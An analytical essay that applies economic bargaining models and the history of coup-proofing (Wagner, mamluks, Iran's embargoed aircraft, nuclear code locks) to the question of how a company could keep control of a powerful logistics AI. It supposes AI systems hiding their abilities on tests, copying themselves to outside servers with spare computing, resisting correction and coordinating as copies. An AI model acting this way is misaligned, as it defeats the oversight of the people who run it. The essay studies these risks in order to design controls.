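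The best-known argument that people will always have something to trade comes from the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. The economics writer Noah Smith applies it to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 Noahpinion essay, reposted with clarifications in 2026. Suppose an hour's medical appointment is worth $1,000 if an AI conducts it and $200 if a human doctor does. If the same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, using it on the patient wastes $1,000, so the AI should do the engineering and the human should see the patient.

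Smith says this argument holds even if computing gets cheaper. As AI produces more, society has more to spend on AI's best uses, so diverting computing to lesser uses means giving up more and more. The argument requires that computing be scarce for reasons that do not affect people. If more energy were enough to make more computing, the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford food. Smith thinks this unlikely, partly because governments would step in and partly because chip factories have bottlenecks of their own. The cost of a factory has doubled about every four years, while energy prices have hardly changed. Even so, Smith now presents the essay as a case for limiting the land and energy that data centres may use.

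Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but cities still stopped keeping them. Smith explains that cities found better uses for the land under the stables and for the time of the people who looked after the animals. *On comparative advantage and AGI* also uses the example of horses, and adds that comparative advantage does not guarantee enough jobs or a decent wage. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, warns that wages could fall below what people need to live, even though two centuries of automation have raised them.

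Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that people add something, so independence is below 1. Exchange leaves people better off than before only if what they add exceeds the share they need. Smith's doctor adds $200 an hour, but whether that is a good living depends on what land, food and energy cost once AI competes for them. And people receive the value of what they add only if the AI cannot get the same thing for less from someone else.

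In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) tests the argument in a formal model of an economy in which AI can do all useful work, given enough computing. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and suggests energy and logistics as examples. In the model, AI ends up working on every bottleneck, even where people have a comparative advantage, because human labour is in fixed supply and any bottleneck left to people alone would hold back everything else. Wages settle at or below the cost of the computing that would replace the worker, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

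Workers as a group nevertheless earn at least as much as they did before AI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines a small, representative group of workers moving to a zone without AI, where they produce what they would have produced before AI. If the economy was already making the best use of everyone, the move cannot raise total output. The group must therefore have been adding at least as much to output outside the zone as it produces inside, and in a competitive market its wages match what it adds.

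High wages of this kind give workers almost no leverage. Suppose AI does every kind of work and has 99 times the computing needed to replicate all human labour. Labour's share of income is then 1%, and a strike by every worker on Earth would cut output by 1%. In Mohseni's terms, independence is 0.99, so exchange could leave people better off only if AI had made resources more than a hundred times as productive in their hands. That is possible, and economic growth would help by reducing the share people need. Mohseni doubts that the share can shrink indefinitely, because people will always need some land, food and energy.

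Restrepo and Mohseni reach such different conclusions about people's welfare because they make different assumptions about what people can keep. Restrepo's proof treats computing and human skill as the only scarce resources, so the workers in the zone need no land or energy that the AI economy could bid away from them. In Mohseni's model, this means people lose nothing from a breakdown, and Mohseni agrees that they would then keep their old standard of living. Restrepo acknowledges that wages could fall if land or energy were also scarce, but argues that wages and rents together would still rise because people own the land. Smith similarly assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits.

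The outcome for people then depends on whether their ownership survives the loss of their leverage. Mohseni points out that somebody has to enforce property law against an AI that no longer needs people. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on how much that AI cares about them. If the law is enforced by a constraint built into the first AI, that constraint is a form of alignment. The economists' models assume enforcement, which is reasonable for most economic questions but not for this one.

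In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) asks instead what kind of AI people should build. Workers become more valuable when machines extend what they can do, but replaceable when machines imitate them. Jet engines, for example, let each pilot carry passengers much farther, and the number of pilots grew because people flew more. Someone who controls an asset that production cannot do without gets a higher income and a say in decisions, and knowledge in a person's head is an asset that nobody can easily take away. Brynjolfsson warns, however, that engineers, managers and policy-makers all have too much incentive to automate, and he does not predict that AI will be built to extend workers' abilities.

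In Mohseni's model, this proposal amounts to keeping AI's independence low. That would keep a good deal for people possible, but it would not by itself prevent a strong bargainer from paying them badly. Mohseni grants that independence need not rise with capability if new tasks for people keep appearing, and Lee and Cotra in effect disagree about whether it will rise. If Lee is right, AI could become very capable while its independence stayed near zero for decades.

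### Many AIs and many people

The model treats all AI systems as a single party, which may understate people's bargaining power, since rival AIs would have to compete for their help. Mohseni shows that such competition can raise people's share as far as 1 − θ, the most that any AI would give. That limit is 0.4 of the resources when independence (θ) is 0.6, but only 0.05 when it is 0.95, however many AIs compete. Copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, might also bargain together instead of competing.

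People are not a single party either. Their average outcome can hide a small group that controls a chokepoint and does very well while everyone else loses.

A model of two parties cannot show how some AIs might free-ride on others. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, describe competing lineages of AI, each made up of systems that share the same weights and infrastructure. A lineage that helps people gives up some of the resources it could have used to spread. If the help makes people richer and better able to support AI, every lineage benefits, including those that contributed nothing. So even if all AI depends on people, the lineages that do not help them may spread faster.

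In this model, dependence favours helpful AI only if people direct their own help at it. The systems in a lineage share so much that one fault can disable many of them at once, and people then have to restore them. If people give priority to lineages that have helped them, helpfulness works as insurance against such failures. But people must be able to tell which lineages deserve priority. If restoration is all that people provide, and they judge this with less than a certain accuracy, no helpfulness survives, even if AI cannot restore itself at all. Checking also takes effort, and people who leave it to others still benefit. In the delivery company's case, a supplier who automatically renews every licence gives an AI no reason to treat the company well.

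Lo and Zhao do find one protection in dependence alone: under their model's assumptions, AI that cannot restore itself cannot drive the human population to zero. As the population shrinks, AI systems become less able to recover from failures, so their numbers and the harm they do also decline. People could still end up much worse off than before.

### Doing well and being obeyed

Mohseni's main results concern how well people do, and an AI can treat people well without obeying them. If the logistics AI ignored the managers, picked its own routes and customers, and doubled the company's profits, the company would be doing well but would not be in control. An AI that obeys every order from its owner may still leave everyone else worse off, in which case everyone else is really bargaining with the owner.

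Mohseni extends the model so that people value control, meaning the ability to correct the AI, as well as resources. Correction threatens the AI's goal, so the AI loses something by conceding control. If people care enough about control that no amount of wealth would make up for losing all of it, a strong AI bargainer that does not care about them always leaves them worse off than before. This is true even if the AI's goal is modest and it could easily feed everyone. More effective correction makes matters harder for people, because the AI then has more to lose by allowing it.

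However, this extension leaves out independence. The AI in it works equally well whether or not people get anything, so the result does not show whether people could get the AI to obey in exchange for something it needs. The holder of a chip licence has that exchange in mind.

The threat of not renewing the licence works better for some orders than for others. A system that values staying in operation has reason to obey if obeying is less bad for it than losing the licence. The company could use the threat to make the AI change its routes or open its accounts to inspection. It could not use the threat to make the AI help install its own replacement, because the AI would stop running either way. The company could still let the licence lapse, but that would only stop the AI. Rulers face the same limit with a general who expects to be executed after resigning.

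## How much strength a ruler can safely give

A ruler who cannot easily deter a general with threats can still decide, before any trouble starts, how strong the general will be. McMahon and Slantchev modeled this decision. In their model, the ruler chooses how much strength to give the general and cannot take it back later.

### The general's choice

The ruler moves first and picks a general from one of several social groups, some of which do better under the regime than others. The ruler also chooses how competent the general will be and how many soldiers and weapons to provide. The general then stays loyal or attempts a coup. A separate threat arrives only after that, which may be a foreign army or a rebellion at home. The general has to fight it unless a coup was attempted and failed, in which case the ruler has to fight it without the general.

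The general's strength, S, is competence multiplied by resources. On the same scale, the ruler's guard has strength 1 and the outside threat has strength T. In any fight, each side's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength. A general of strength 4 would therefore win a coup with probability 4/5 and beat a threat of strength 6 with probability 4/10.

Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, and death or prison is worth 0. Life under the present ruler is worth something in between, the status quo benefit, b. A coup costs the general c, win or lose. A loyal general keeps b only if the army beats the threat, so loyalty is worth

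b × S/(S + T).

A rebel has to win twice, first against the guard and then against the threat, so a coup is worth

S/(S + 1) × S/(S + T) − c.

The general stays loyal if loyalty is worth at least as much as the coup. Dividing both by the chance of beating the threat gives the loyalty condition:

S/(S + 1) ≤ b + c × (S + T)/S.

The left side is the chance that a coup succeeds. The right side is what the general already has, plus the cost of the coup, multiplied by a factor that grows with the threat. The factor is needed because a rebel bears the cost for certain but enjoys power only if the army beats the threat. A greater threat therefore makes loyalty more attractive.

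With a status quo benefit of 0.3, a coup cost of 0.2, a general of competence 24 and a threat of 6, a ruler who didn't have to worry about loyalty would provide a quarter of a unit of resources. That gives the general a strength of 6, which is enough to beat the threat half the time. The ruler stops there because, in the model, one unit of resources costs as much as being certain of staying in power is worth. Raising the general's strength from 6 to 7 would add 3.8 percentage points to the chance of winning but cost the equivalent of 4.2.

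But a general of strength 6 would revolt, because a coup would succeed 86% of the time and the right side of the condition is only 0.3 + 0.2 × 2, or 70%. At strength 4, both sides equal 80%, and the general is barely willing to stay loyal. To rule out a coup, the ruler therefore provides a strength of 4, which beats the threat 40% of the time, ten percentage points less than a strength of 6 would.

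The ruler could recover those points by making the general more content or by raising the cost of a coup. Full strength becomes safe if the status quo benefit rises from 0.3 to about 0.46, or if the coup cost rises from 0.2 to about 0.28. A smaller change in the cost is enough because, at full strength, the cost counts twice in the condition.

A graver threat would also remove the restriction. Against a threat of 10, the ruler can safely provide all the strength worth paying for, about 5.5, though the army wins only 35% of the time. With no threat, the ruler could safely provide a strength of at most 1. The model ends with the battle, but a general who was loyal at strength 4 during the war would have reason to revolt once it was won.

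### When only the general knows the threat

The older view was that coups become more likely as threats grow, because a grave threat forces the ruler to build a strong army. It overlooked the fact that plotters inherit the threat, as officers in Mali did when they overthrew the president in March 2012 during a rebellion by Tuareg fighters. (Mali also shows that a threat in plain view does not always deter a coup.)

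The political scientist Michael Desch argued in 1999 that governments control their armies best when foreign threats are grave. McMahon and Slantchev go further, arguing that no coup happens, however large or small the threat is, as long as the ruler knows its size. The ruler can then work out how much strength is safe to give the army, although that army may be too weak for the threat. A coup can happen only if the ruler gets this calculation wrong, which McMahon and Slantchev think happens because generals know more about the enemy than rulers do.

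Suppose the threat in the example may be either 2 or 6, and only the general knows which. Loyalty is harder to secure when the threat is small, because a general who rebelled would probably survive it. To be sure of loyalty in both cases, the ruler must limit the general's strength to about 2.17, which beats the large threat only 27% of the time.

| General's strength | If the threat is 2 | If the threat is 6 |
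|---|---|---|
| 2.17 (safe course) | Loyal; the ruler survives 52% of the time | Loyal; the ruler survives 27% of the time |
| 4 (risky course) | Coup; the ruler survives less than 2% of the time | Loyal; the ruler survives 40% of the time |

The ruler does so badly after a coup because it succeeds four times in five, and when it fails, the ruler has to face the threat without a competent general. With these numbers, the risky course is better only if the ruler thinks the chance of the small threat is below about 9%, or about 21% if resources were free. Even a ruler who takes the risky course does not provide the strength of 6 that would be best against the large threat, and so is exposed to both a coup and the large threat.

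Asking the general how big the threat is would tell the ruler nothing, because in the example the general does better if the ruler believes it is 6, whatever the truth. If the threat is really 2, the extra strength makes a coup worthwhile and doubles the general's payoff, from 0.16 to 0.33. If it is really 6, the extra strength raises a loyal general's payoff from 0.08 to 0.12. Every general would therefore report a threat of 6. McMahon (2015), in *Protecting the State*, makes the same point about real armies, which have reason to slant their reports if honesty would bring restrictions. Rulers know this and distrust even honest assessments. They often set up separate intelligence services to get a second opinion, but Egypt's president Nasser still had poor information about the threat before the war of 1967.

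The historical evidence fits the model without proving it. Saddam Hussein relaxed his restrictions on the Iraqi army while it was fighting Iran for the survival of the state. Muammar Qaddafi, who faced only moderate threats for most of his 42 years in power, kept Libya's army weak. McMahon also cites two statistical studies that found coups are less common during wars and international crises. During a war, a ruler and a general have less room to disagree about the enemy, as the model requires. But officers also have fewer opportunities to plot, which is how one of the studies explains its result. Neither study directly measured disagreement about the threat, which is hard to do.

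### Able generals and safe ones

Many scholars think that rulers who fear coups promote loyal but mediocre subordinates. In Uganda, Milton Obote demoted General Idi Amin after coming to fear his cunning, but Amin overthrew him in 1971. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained this behaviour with a formal model in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). As McMahon and Slantchev summarise it, a competent agent is better at seeing when the ruler's enemy is weak, and therefore better placed to betray the ruler by doing nothing about that enemy. A less competent agent is more likely to be loyal and costs less to keep loyal. The ruler still avoids complete fools, because they would waste resources on harmless enemies. One of the model's creators later called it a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), meaning one that illustrates an idea but is no use for precise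 forecasts.

McMahon and Slantchev reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, the ruler always hires the most competent general available and controls the danger by limiting resources. The general's loyalty depends on strength, whether it comes from skill or soldiers, but only soldiers cost money. A strength of 4 takes a sixth of a unit of resources with a general of competence 24, and twice as much with a general of competence 12. McMahon and Slantchev also object that Egorov and Sonin's definition of competence has nothing to do with winning. Hiring a mediocre agent to save on pay is much less attractive if that agent is more likely to lose to the enemy.

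The two models disagree mainly because Egorov and Sonin use "competence" to mean knowing how dangerous the enemy is, while McMahon and Slantchev use it to mean fighting well. But in both models, disloyalty comes from the agent knowing things the ruler does not. If generals who fight better also understand the enemy better, hiring the best one widens the knowledge gap that makes coups possible.

In the worked example, suppose the ruler thinks threats of 2 and 6 are equally likely, and can hire a general who knows no more than that. This general would stay loyal up to a strength of about 2.8, compared with 2.17 for one who knows the actual threat, because an uninformed general cannot wait for the small threat before revolting. With these numbers, the ruler would be better off with an uninformed general of competence 19 than with an informed one of competence 24. If the uninformed general were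 much less competent than that, the extra resources he needed would outweigh the benefit of his ignorance.

Zakharov (2016) presents a third model in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*. He also tries to explain why dictators sometimes prefer incompetent people, and looks at the alternatives open to subordinates. Those alternatives affect dependence. In Emerson's terms, an able minister who could find another post depends less on the dictator than a mediocre one who could not.

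### Why tanks go with fewer coups

Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues (2022) found in *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* that countries whose armies had more armoured vehicles per soldier were less likely to experience coup attempts. They compared the number of armoured vehicles per 100 ground troops with records of coup attempts in countries around the world from 1979 to 2019. At least one attempt took place in 155 of 6,153 country-years, or about 2.5%. The predicted chance of an attempt in a given year was 3.5% for an army with no armoured vehicles and 1.8% for one with about three per 100 soldiers, a level that about a quarter of the sample exceeded.

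Choulis and colleagues think the pattern exists because tanks make a failed coup more destructive. Plotters have to prepare in secret, so they cannot be sure how many other units will join them. If some units resist and both sides have armour, the result may be a battle in the capital. Tank units are also usually based outside the city, and people can see them coming. During the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016, civilians blocked the gates of some bases to keep the tanks from leaving. Another possible explanation is that new equipment keeps officers content, and the political scientist Samuel Huntington advised new democracies to give their soldiers "toys" for this reason. Choulis and colleagues doubt that this is the main explanation, because the pattern remains when they compare armies with similar budgets.

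This explanation fits McMahon and Slantchev's model, in which tanks would raise both the general's strength and the cost of a coup. In the worked example, raising the coup cost from 0.2 to 0.28 was enough to make a strength of 6 safe. But the evidence is indirect. Choulis and colleagues did not observe what plotters expected, and had no data on where each country kept its tanks or which units had them. Richer countries also mechanise more. They allow for income, type of government, recent conflict and other factors, but a statistical study like theirs cannot rule out every other difference between countries. They also found no link between mechanisation and whether a coup succeeded once it had begun, which, if that is right, means that tanks deter attempts without making them more likely to fail.

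### Rationing an AI's computing

For the delivery company's AI, competence is what the system can do with a given amount of computing, and resources are the computing and the access to accounts and booking systems. Limiting the computing limits the system's strength only while its competence stays the same. If the company installs a version that is twice as competent and gives it the same amount of computing, a strength of 4 becomes 8. The ruler in the model knows the general's exact competence, but the company has to rely on tests, and the AI might conceal some of its ability.

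The company also knows less than its AI about the work. The AI sees every order, road closure and carrier's price, so it can tell whether the week before Christmas will be easy or hard. If the managers always provide only enough computing for an easy week, they lose parcels in the hard ones. But if they always provide enough for a hard week, the AI could use the spare computing in easy weeks to copy itself to another firm's servers. A general facing a small threat is tempted for a slightly different reason, which is the better chance of living to enjoy power. Both problems arise because the manager or ruler doesn't know how hard the job is, so an independent estimate would help with both. The company could get one from human planners, but only if it still employed some.

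McMahon and Slantchev's result about competence would support using the most capable model available and giving it little computing, while Egorov and Sonin's would support using a less capable model. Egorov and Sonin's worry seems more relevant to AI, because a system that is better at logistics will usually also understand more about the company's logistics than its managers do. The company can also reduce the danger by choosing resources, such as a live traffic feed, that help with the job but would be little use in a revolt. General-purpose computing and a bank account could help with both. McMahon and Slantchev assume that everything a general receives is equally useful for his job and for a revolt, although they admit that submarines and fighter jets may not be.

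Other assumptions are harder to apply to AI. The model assumes that every general wants to rule. Formally, the status quo benefit and the coup cost add up to less than 1, since otherwise no general would rebel even if success were certain. An AI may not want to rule. If it is well aligned, its status quo benefit might be 0.9, and with a coup cost of 0.2 it would stay loyal at any strength. But while rulers can guess how content a general is from the general's group, nobody has an equally simple way to tell what an AI wants. A company that restricts an aligned AI therefore loses parcels for no benefit, and it may never learn that the restriction was unnecessary.

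The general also fears the same enemy as the ruler, but the AI may not. If the delivery company went bankrupt, its creditors might sell the system to a competitor, and it would keep working there. Paine argues that a competent army, which can often outlast the ruler, stays loyal only against movements that endanger the whole elite. In the worked example, if the outside threat could not harm the general, the most strength the ruler could safely provide would fall from 4 to 1. A general with a strength of 1 would beat a threat of 6 only one time in seven. Some dangers might threaten both a company and its AI, such as hackers who wanted to erase the company's records and the system, but these would influence only an AI that cared about being erased.

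A general whose coup fails faces death or prison, but an AI with a backup copy on another server might lose only a few hours' work. Choulis and colleagues' explanation also depends on plotters not knowing who will join them. Copies of the same model might predict one another much better than officers can, in which case the risk of failed coordination would deter them less.

The company has an advantage over the ruler because it pays for computing as the AI uses it, and may be able to cut off the supply after trouble starts, whereas a general keeps the soldiers and weapons during a coup. In the worked example, a coup at strength 6 succeeds 86% of the time, and the general stays loyal if the chance of success is 70% or lower. If cutting off supplies defeated about one in five of the coups that would otherwise have succeeded, without otherwise hurting the ruler, the ruler could safely provide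 the full strength of 6.

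## Controlled supply in practice

Cutting off a rebellious army's supplies helps only if the army runs out before it wins. In June 2023 the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force that depended on the state for money and ammunition, mutinied and came within about 200 kilometres of Moscow in a day. The Defence Ministry had been restricting Wagner's supplies for months. Older cases involve dependence on an owner, foreign factories or secret codes.

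### Wagner's shells and contracts

Wagner began in 2014 as a volunteer battalion in eastern Ukraine. Its head, Yevgeny Prigozhin, had grown rich on government catering contracts, but most of Wagner's money and equipment came from Russian military intelligence, according to *Wagner's March on Moscow Left Unresolved Challenges in its Wake*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute. After the mutiny, President Putin said the state had paid all of Wagner's costs, including 86 billion roubles in wages and bonuses between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Interfax's *Wagner Group fully funded from Russian budget*.

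Wagner joined the invasion of Ukraine in spring 2022, after the regular army had suffered heavy losses. Prigozhin recruited convicts by promising pardons to those who survived six months, and by the end of the year the force had about 50,000 men. *Russia after the Wagner Mutiny* (Lassila and Zavadskaya, 2023) describes companies like Wagner as extensions of the army with more freedom on the ground, and adds that such unofficial forces can also help a president keep the official elite in check.

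Early in 2023 the authorities stopped Wagner from recruiting in prisons, and a dispute over shells began. Anchorage Daily News' *Leaked US files show deep rift between Russian military and Wagner chief* (2023) describes the dispute using American intelligence documents. Russia's security service, the FSB, found that the army had only partly met Wagner's requests during the first half of February. On 12 February General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the General Staff, reportedly ordered the supplies stopped. Five days later Wagner sent him a written request for ammunition. As Prigozhin's public attacks grew fiercer, ministry officials proposed doubling the supply, while the ministry publicly denied withholding ammunition. Prigozhin then posted a photograph of his dead fighters.

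The same documents show that ministry officials could not say for certain whether Wagner was getting ammunition despite the ministry's own embargo, because a task force in Bakhmut, the city Wagner was attacking, handed it out. It is also unclear how much of the shortage was deliberate. American officials thought that the whole Russian military was short of supplies, according to Deccan Herald's *US suspected Wagner boss was preparing to act against Russia*. Mind.ua's *Ukrainian Armed Forces spokesman* gives the Ukrainian army's view that Wagner had enough shells but lacked men.

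Prigozhin could also withhold his troops. In late April he complained of receiving 800 shells a day out of 4,000 and threatened to pull out of Bakhmut, according to *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, April 29, 2023* (2023) from ISW, an American institute that tracks the war. ISW thought the threat helped force the General Staff to resume supplies. Prigozhin denied that the promised shells had come. He also said that the Defense Ministry had threatened him with treason charges if he withdrew, according to The Moscow Times' *Prigozhin Claims 'Deception' and 'Threats' from Defense Ministry* (2023). In Emerson's terms, neither side had much of a power advantage while the battle lasted, because the army needed Bakhmut and Wagner needed shells.

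That changed when Russia declared victory there in late May. The regular army then faced Ukraine's counteroffensive without Wagner, which weakened Prigozhin's bargaining position, according to CEPA, a research centre in Washington. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Shoigu vs. Prigozhin* (2023) reported that on 11 June the defence ministry announced that all volunteer formations must sign contracts with it by 1 July. The order would in effect have put Wagner under Prigozhin's enemy, the defence minister Sergei Shoigu. Prigozhin apparently offered instead to join the National Guard, which reports directly to Putin, but the authorities refused, according to RUSI's *Prigozhin's Rebellion*.

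In a recording in The Spectator's *Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin breaks his silence*, Prigozhin said that only about 2% of his men had agreed to move to the army and that he had planned to hand over Wagner's equipment on 30 June. On 23 June he accused the army of firing missiles at one of his camps, which the ministry denied, and sent his columns into Russia. One took the military headquarters at Rostov-on-Don, the war's logistical hub, and another drove towards Moscow. Most ground forces did not intervene, but Wagner shot down several aircraft, and at least twelve pilots died.

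On the evening of 24 June the columns turned back. Under a deal credited to President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus, the authorities dropped the charges and Prigozhin agreed to leave for Belarus. Two months later an explosion brought down his private jet and killed him.

### Whether dependence restrained the mutiny or provoked it

One reading is that dependence kept the mutiny small, because a force that lived on state supplies could demand better terms from the state but could hardly replace it. Most analysts think Prigozhin's aims were limited. CEPA calls the march an attempt to renegotiate a contract, and The Loop's *The downfall of Prigozhin* notes that he went on negotiating while his columns advanced. Re: Russia, a journal of Russian affairs, compares the march to army mutinies in Africa, in which soldiers threaten force to get their complaints about pay or conditions heard and usually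 try to avoid using it. RUSI comes closest to this reading in its commentary on the march, arguing that no faction in Russia could be sure of surviving without Putin.

However, in none of these accounts did the columns stop for lack of fuel or shells. Prigozhin said that he wanted to avoid bloodshed. Re: Russia points to the mined bridges and waiting troops near Moscow, and to Putin's refusal to talk. Wagner also had stocks. Western intelligence had seen it massing weapons and ammunition beforehand, according to Bertrand, Marquardt and colleagues in *US officials saw signs Prigozhin was planning challenge to Russian military*. The ministry could starve an offensive of supplies over several weeks, but the march was over in about a day. If dependence restrained Prigozhin, it did so by limiting what he could hope to gain rather than his ability to march.

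The other reading is that using supply as a weapon caused the mutiny. The German Marshall Fund's *Russia's Rebellion and Its Aftermath* describes months of denied resources and recruits, followed by a march to win Putin's support. But Wagner went on fighting at Bakhmut for about three months after Gerasimov's reported order, while Prigozhin complained, threatened to leave and got at least some of what he wanted. He could not bargain away the contract order, which ABC News' *A year ago, Russian mercenary chief Yevgeny Prigozhin challenged the Kremlin* calls the apparent final trigger. A shortage of shells could end the following week, but the order would have permanently ended Wagner's independence on a known date, and Prigozhin marched eight days before that date.

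Some evidence counts against this reading too. Ukrainska Pravda's *US intelligence knew that Prigozhin was planning coup in Russia* (2023) cites a single anonymous source who said the complaints about ammunition were a deliberate cover for a planned challenge. Bertrand and colleagues' sources disagree about how long Prigozhin had been planning. Even so, the timing fits the contract order much better than the dispute over shells. Rationing made Prigozhin hostile, and the prospect of losing his force altogether gave him a reason to use it while he still could.

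The ministry failed to prevent the mutiny, but Wagner remained just as dependent. Within months Wagner was no longer an independent power, and Prigozhin had found no other state to pay and arm it on the same scale.

### Soldiers who belonged to the ruler

Muslim rulers from Spain to Bengal bought soldiers to make them more dependent. *Slave Soldiers and Islam* (Pipes, 1981) describes how a ruler typically acquired a boy from a non-Muslim region who was old enough to train but still young enough to mould. The boy converted to Islam, trained for five to eight years and could then rise to the highest ranks of the army, and sometimes of the government. Rulers usually turned to such men two or three generations after their dynasty took power, when they no longer trusted their existing troops. A slave soldier was far from his own family and relied on his master for pay, rank and prospects, all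 of which the master could withhold.

The arrangement often worked. Pipes notes that slave soldiers could serve competently and faithfully for long periods if the ruler used them judiciously. But they tended to move from the bodyguard into the army and then into provincial government, where they acquired power of their own. Some eventually controlled or replaced the ruler.

In Egypt this took a few months. The sultan as-Salih, who relied heavily on slave soldiers called mamluks, died in November 1249. His son Turanshah arrived from abroad and gave powerful posts to soldiers he had brought with him, as TheCollector's *The Mamluk Sultanate* recounts. He withheld promotion from his father's mamluks, the kind of control that was supposed to keep them obedient. They killed him, and in 1250 one of their commanders, Aybak, became sultan. Mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517.

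Historians often attribute the failure to the personal nature of the bond. A mamluk was loyal to the man who had bought and raised him, and to the comrades he had trained with, but not necessarily to his master's heirs. The mamluks' own rulers had the same trouble. The sultan Qalawun died in 1290, and within twenty years three members of his personal slave corps had taken the throne from his family. His descendants later recovered it, but after 1341 most were puppets of powerful commanders.

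A sultan could refuse to promote a trained cavalryman but could not take back his training. Once mamluks governed Egypt, they also controlled the supply, buying and training the next generation themselves.

Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, see a wider drawback to imported slave armies. In the eighth century Christian kings and Muslim rulers stayed in power for similar lengths of time, but later the kings outlasted the Muslim rulers by a growing margin. Blaydes and Chaney argue that kings had to bargain with local lords for troops, and that the resulting limits on royal power made politics more stable. A sultan with an imported army had less need to bargain. The two regions differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of slave soldiers.

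Historians disagree about whether Mamluk politics was a failure. Beaumont (2004) describes how older writers deplored its violence and then had to explain why the system lasted for more than two and a half centuries. Winslow Clifford, a later scholar whom Beaumont discusses, calls the system a "dynamic equilibrium". On that view, it was stable even though individual sultans were not safe.

### American aircraft without American parts

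The Shah of Iran bought an air force that depended on the United States for parts and expertise. When he fell in 1979, it had more than 400 combat aircraft, nearly all of them American. They included 79 F-14 fighters, which the United States sold to no other country. Most of the American technicians left during the revolution. That November, after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage, President Carter stopped shipments of military parts.

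The aircraft kept flying. Iraq invaded Iran ten months later, and the next day Iran sent more than a hundred aircraft to bomb Iraqi targets. The Shah had built up large stocks of parts, and mechanics stripped some aircraft to repair others. But this used up the fleet, and by the mid-1980s Western estimates often put the number fit to fly below a hundred. Iraqi fire and purges of trained officers contributed to the decline along with the embargo.

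Iran meanwhile found other suppliers. Private dealers sold it parts, and so, secretly, did Israel, which did not want Iraq to win. In 1985 and 1986 the American government broke its own embargo by secretly selling Iran anti-tank missiles and parts for air-defence missiles. It wanted Iran's help in freeing Americans held hostage in Lebanon. The kidnappers released three, but in the autumn of 1986 militants in Beirut seized three more. Iranian engineers also learned to make many parts themselves, and some F-14s were still flying forty years after the revolution. In 2008 Congress banned the sale of surplus F-14 parts for fear they would reach Iran.

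The embargo therefore weakened Iran's air force slowly, but it was much less useful for changing Iran's behavior. Iran held the embassy staff for 444 days, including more than a hundred days when it was at war and badly needed parts. The agreement that freed the staff dealt mainly with Iranian money the United States had frozen.

### Locked armouries and coded weapons

Governments can also ration what their own regular units use every day. Quinlivan mentions the Saudi limits on aircraft fuel, and many armies lock live ammunition away when soldiers do not need it. In October 1981 Egypt's security rules forbade live ammunition at the military parade where President Anwar Sadat was reviewing the troops. But an assassination takes little ammunition, and Lieutenant Khalid Islambouli smuggled in enough for him and his accomplices to shoot Sadat dead.

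Jets need tonnes of fuel, which is harder to hide, so the plotters in Turkey's 2016 coup attempt brought in the crews of tanker aircraft to refuel their fighters in the air. These two cases do not show how often rationing works, because plots that never form for lack of ammunition leave no record.

Nuclear weapons need stricter control because losing even one is unacceptable. Around 1960, the United States kept some of its bombs on European allies' aircraft, and members of Congress found them guarded by a single American soldier with a rifle. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. A crew cannot set off a locked weapon without a code, which higher command sends only with an order to fire.

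Feaver calls the difficulty with such locks the always/never dilemma. The weapon must always work when the proper authority orders it and never work otherwise, and most ways of securing one requirement put the other at risk. Suppose an enemy attack has a 10% chance of silencing each person who holds the code. If only one person holds it, a legitimate order has a 10% chance of never getting through. With three holders, any of whom can send the code, that chance falls to 0.1% if the attack affects each of them independently. But if each holder has a 1% chance of leaking the code, the risk of a leak rises from 1% to about 3%.

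Armed forces have settled this in different ways. American missile submarines went without such locks until the 1990s because a code might not reach them in wartime, so crew members had to act together to launch. British submarines can still fire without a code from London. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, said that until 1977 the air force had set the unlocking codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The air force denies it. If Blair was right, the people the locks were meant to restrain had quietly disabled them to be readier to obey orders.

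When Ukraine became independent in 1991, it had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its soil, but Moscow held the codes, so Ukraine could not use the weapons immediately. Many analysts thought its engineers could eventually have bypassed the controls, though they disagreed about how long it would take. By 1996, Ukraine had sent all the warheads to Russia in return for security assurances, compensation and fuel for its nuclear power stations. The codes allowed time to negotiate this deal, but they did not by themselves make Ukraine give up the weapons.

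No crew has ever set off a nuclear weapon without authority, including crews whose weapons had no coded locks, so we can learn little from the record about how much the locks contributed.

### When withholding works, and what that means for AI

These cases differ most clearly in how soon withholding the supply takes effect. A missing code stops a weapon at once, a missing shell delivery hurts an offensive within days, and a missing aircraft part may not matter for years. Each delay has to be compared with how quickly the other side can act. Wagner's shells ran short quickly for a siege, but far too slowly to stop a one-day march. A thirty-day licence for the delivery company's AI has the same weakness, because the AI could act before the licence expires.

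The earlier tests (how soon refusal takes effect, and whether the system can stockpile the input, find it elsewhere, or steal or forge it) explain most of what happened to Iran's aircraft. They don't explain why the Russian ministry gave way over shells, or why Washington sold Iran parts while trying to keep it from getting them. In both cases the supplier wanted something that only the dependent party could provide. A company that relied on one AI to move all its parcels would be in the position the ministry was in that February. Its position would be stronger if it could wait until after Christmas or run the lorries with another system.

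| AI input | Nearest military case | What the case suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Second signature | Coded locks | Refusal works at once, but staff who fear delays may make approval automatic |
| Thirty-day chip licence | Wagner's shells | A fast revolt can finish on the supplies already in hand |
| New chips | Iran's aircraft parts | A cut-off wears the fleet down over years, while smuggling and home production grow |
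| Encrypted weights | Ukraine's warheads | Holding the locked thing gives its holder time to work on the lock |
| Training in a skill | Slave soldiers | The trainer cannot take the skill back, and the trained may come to train others |

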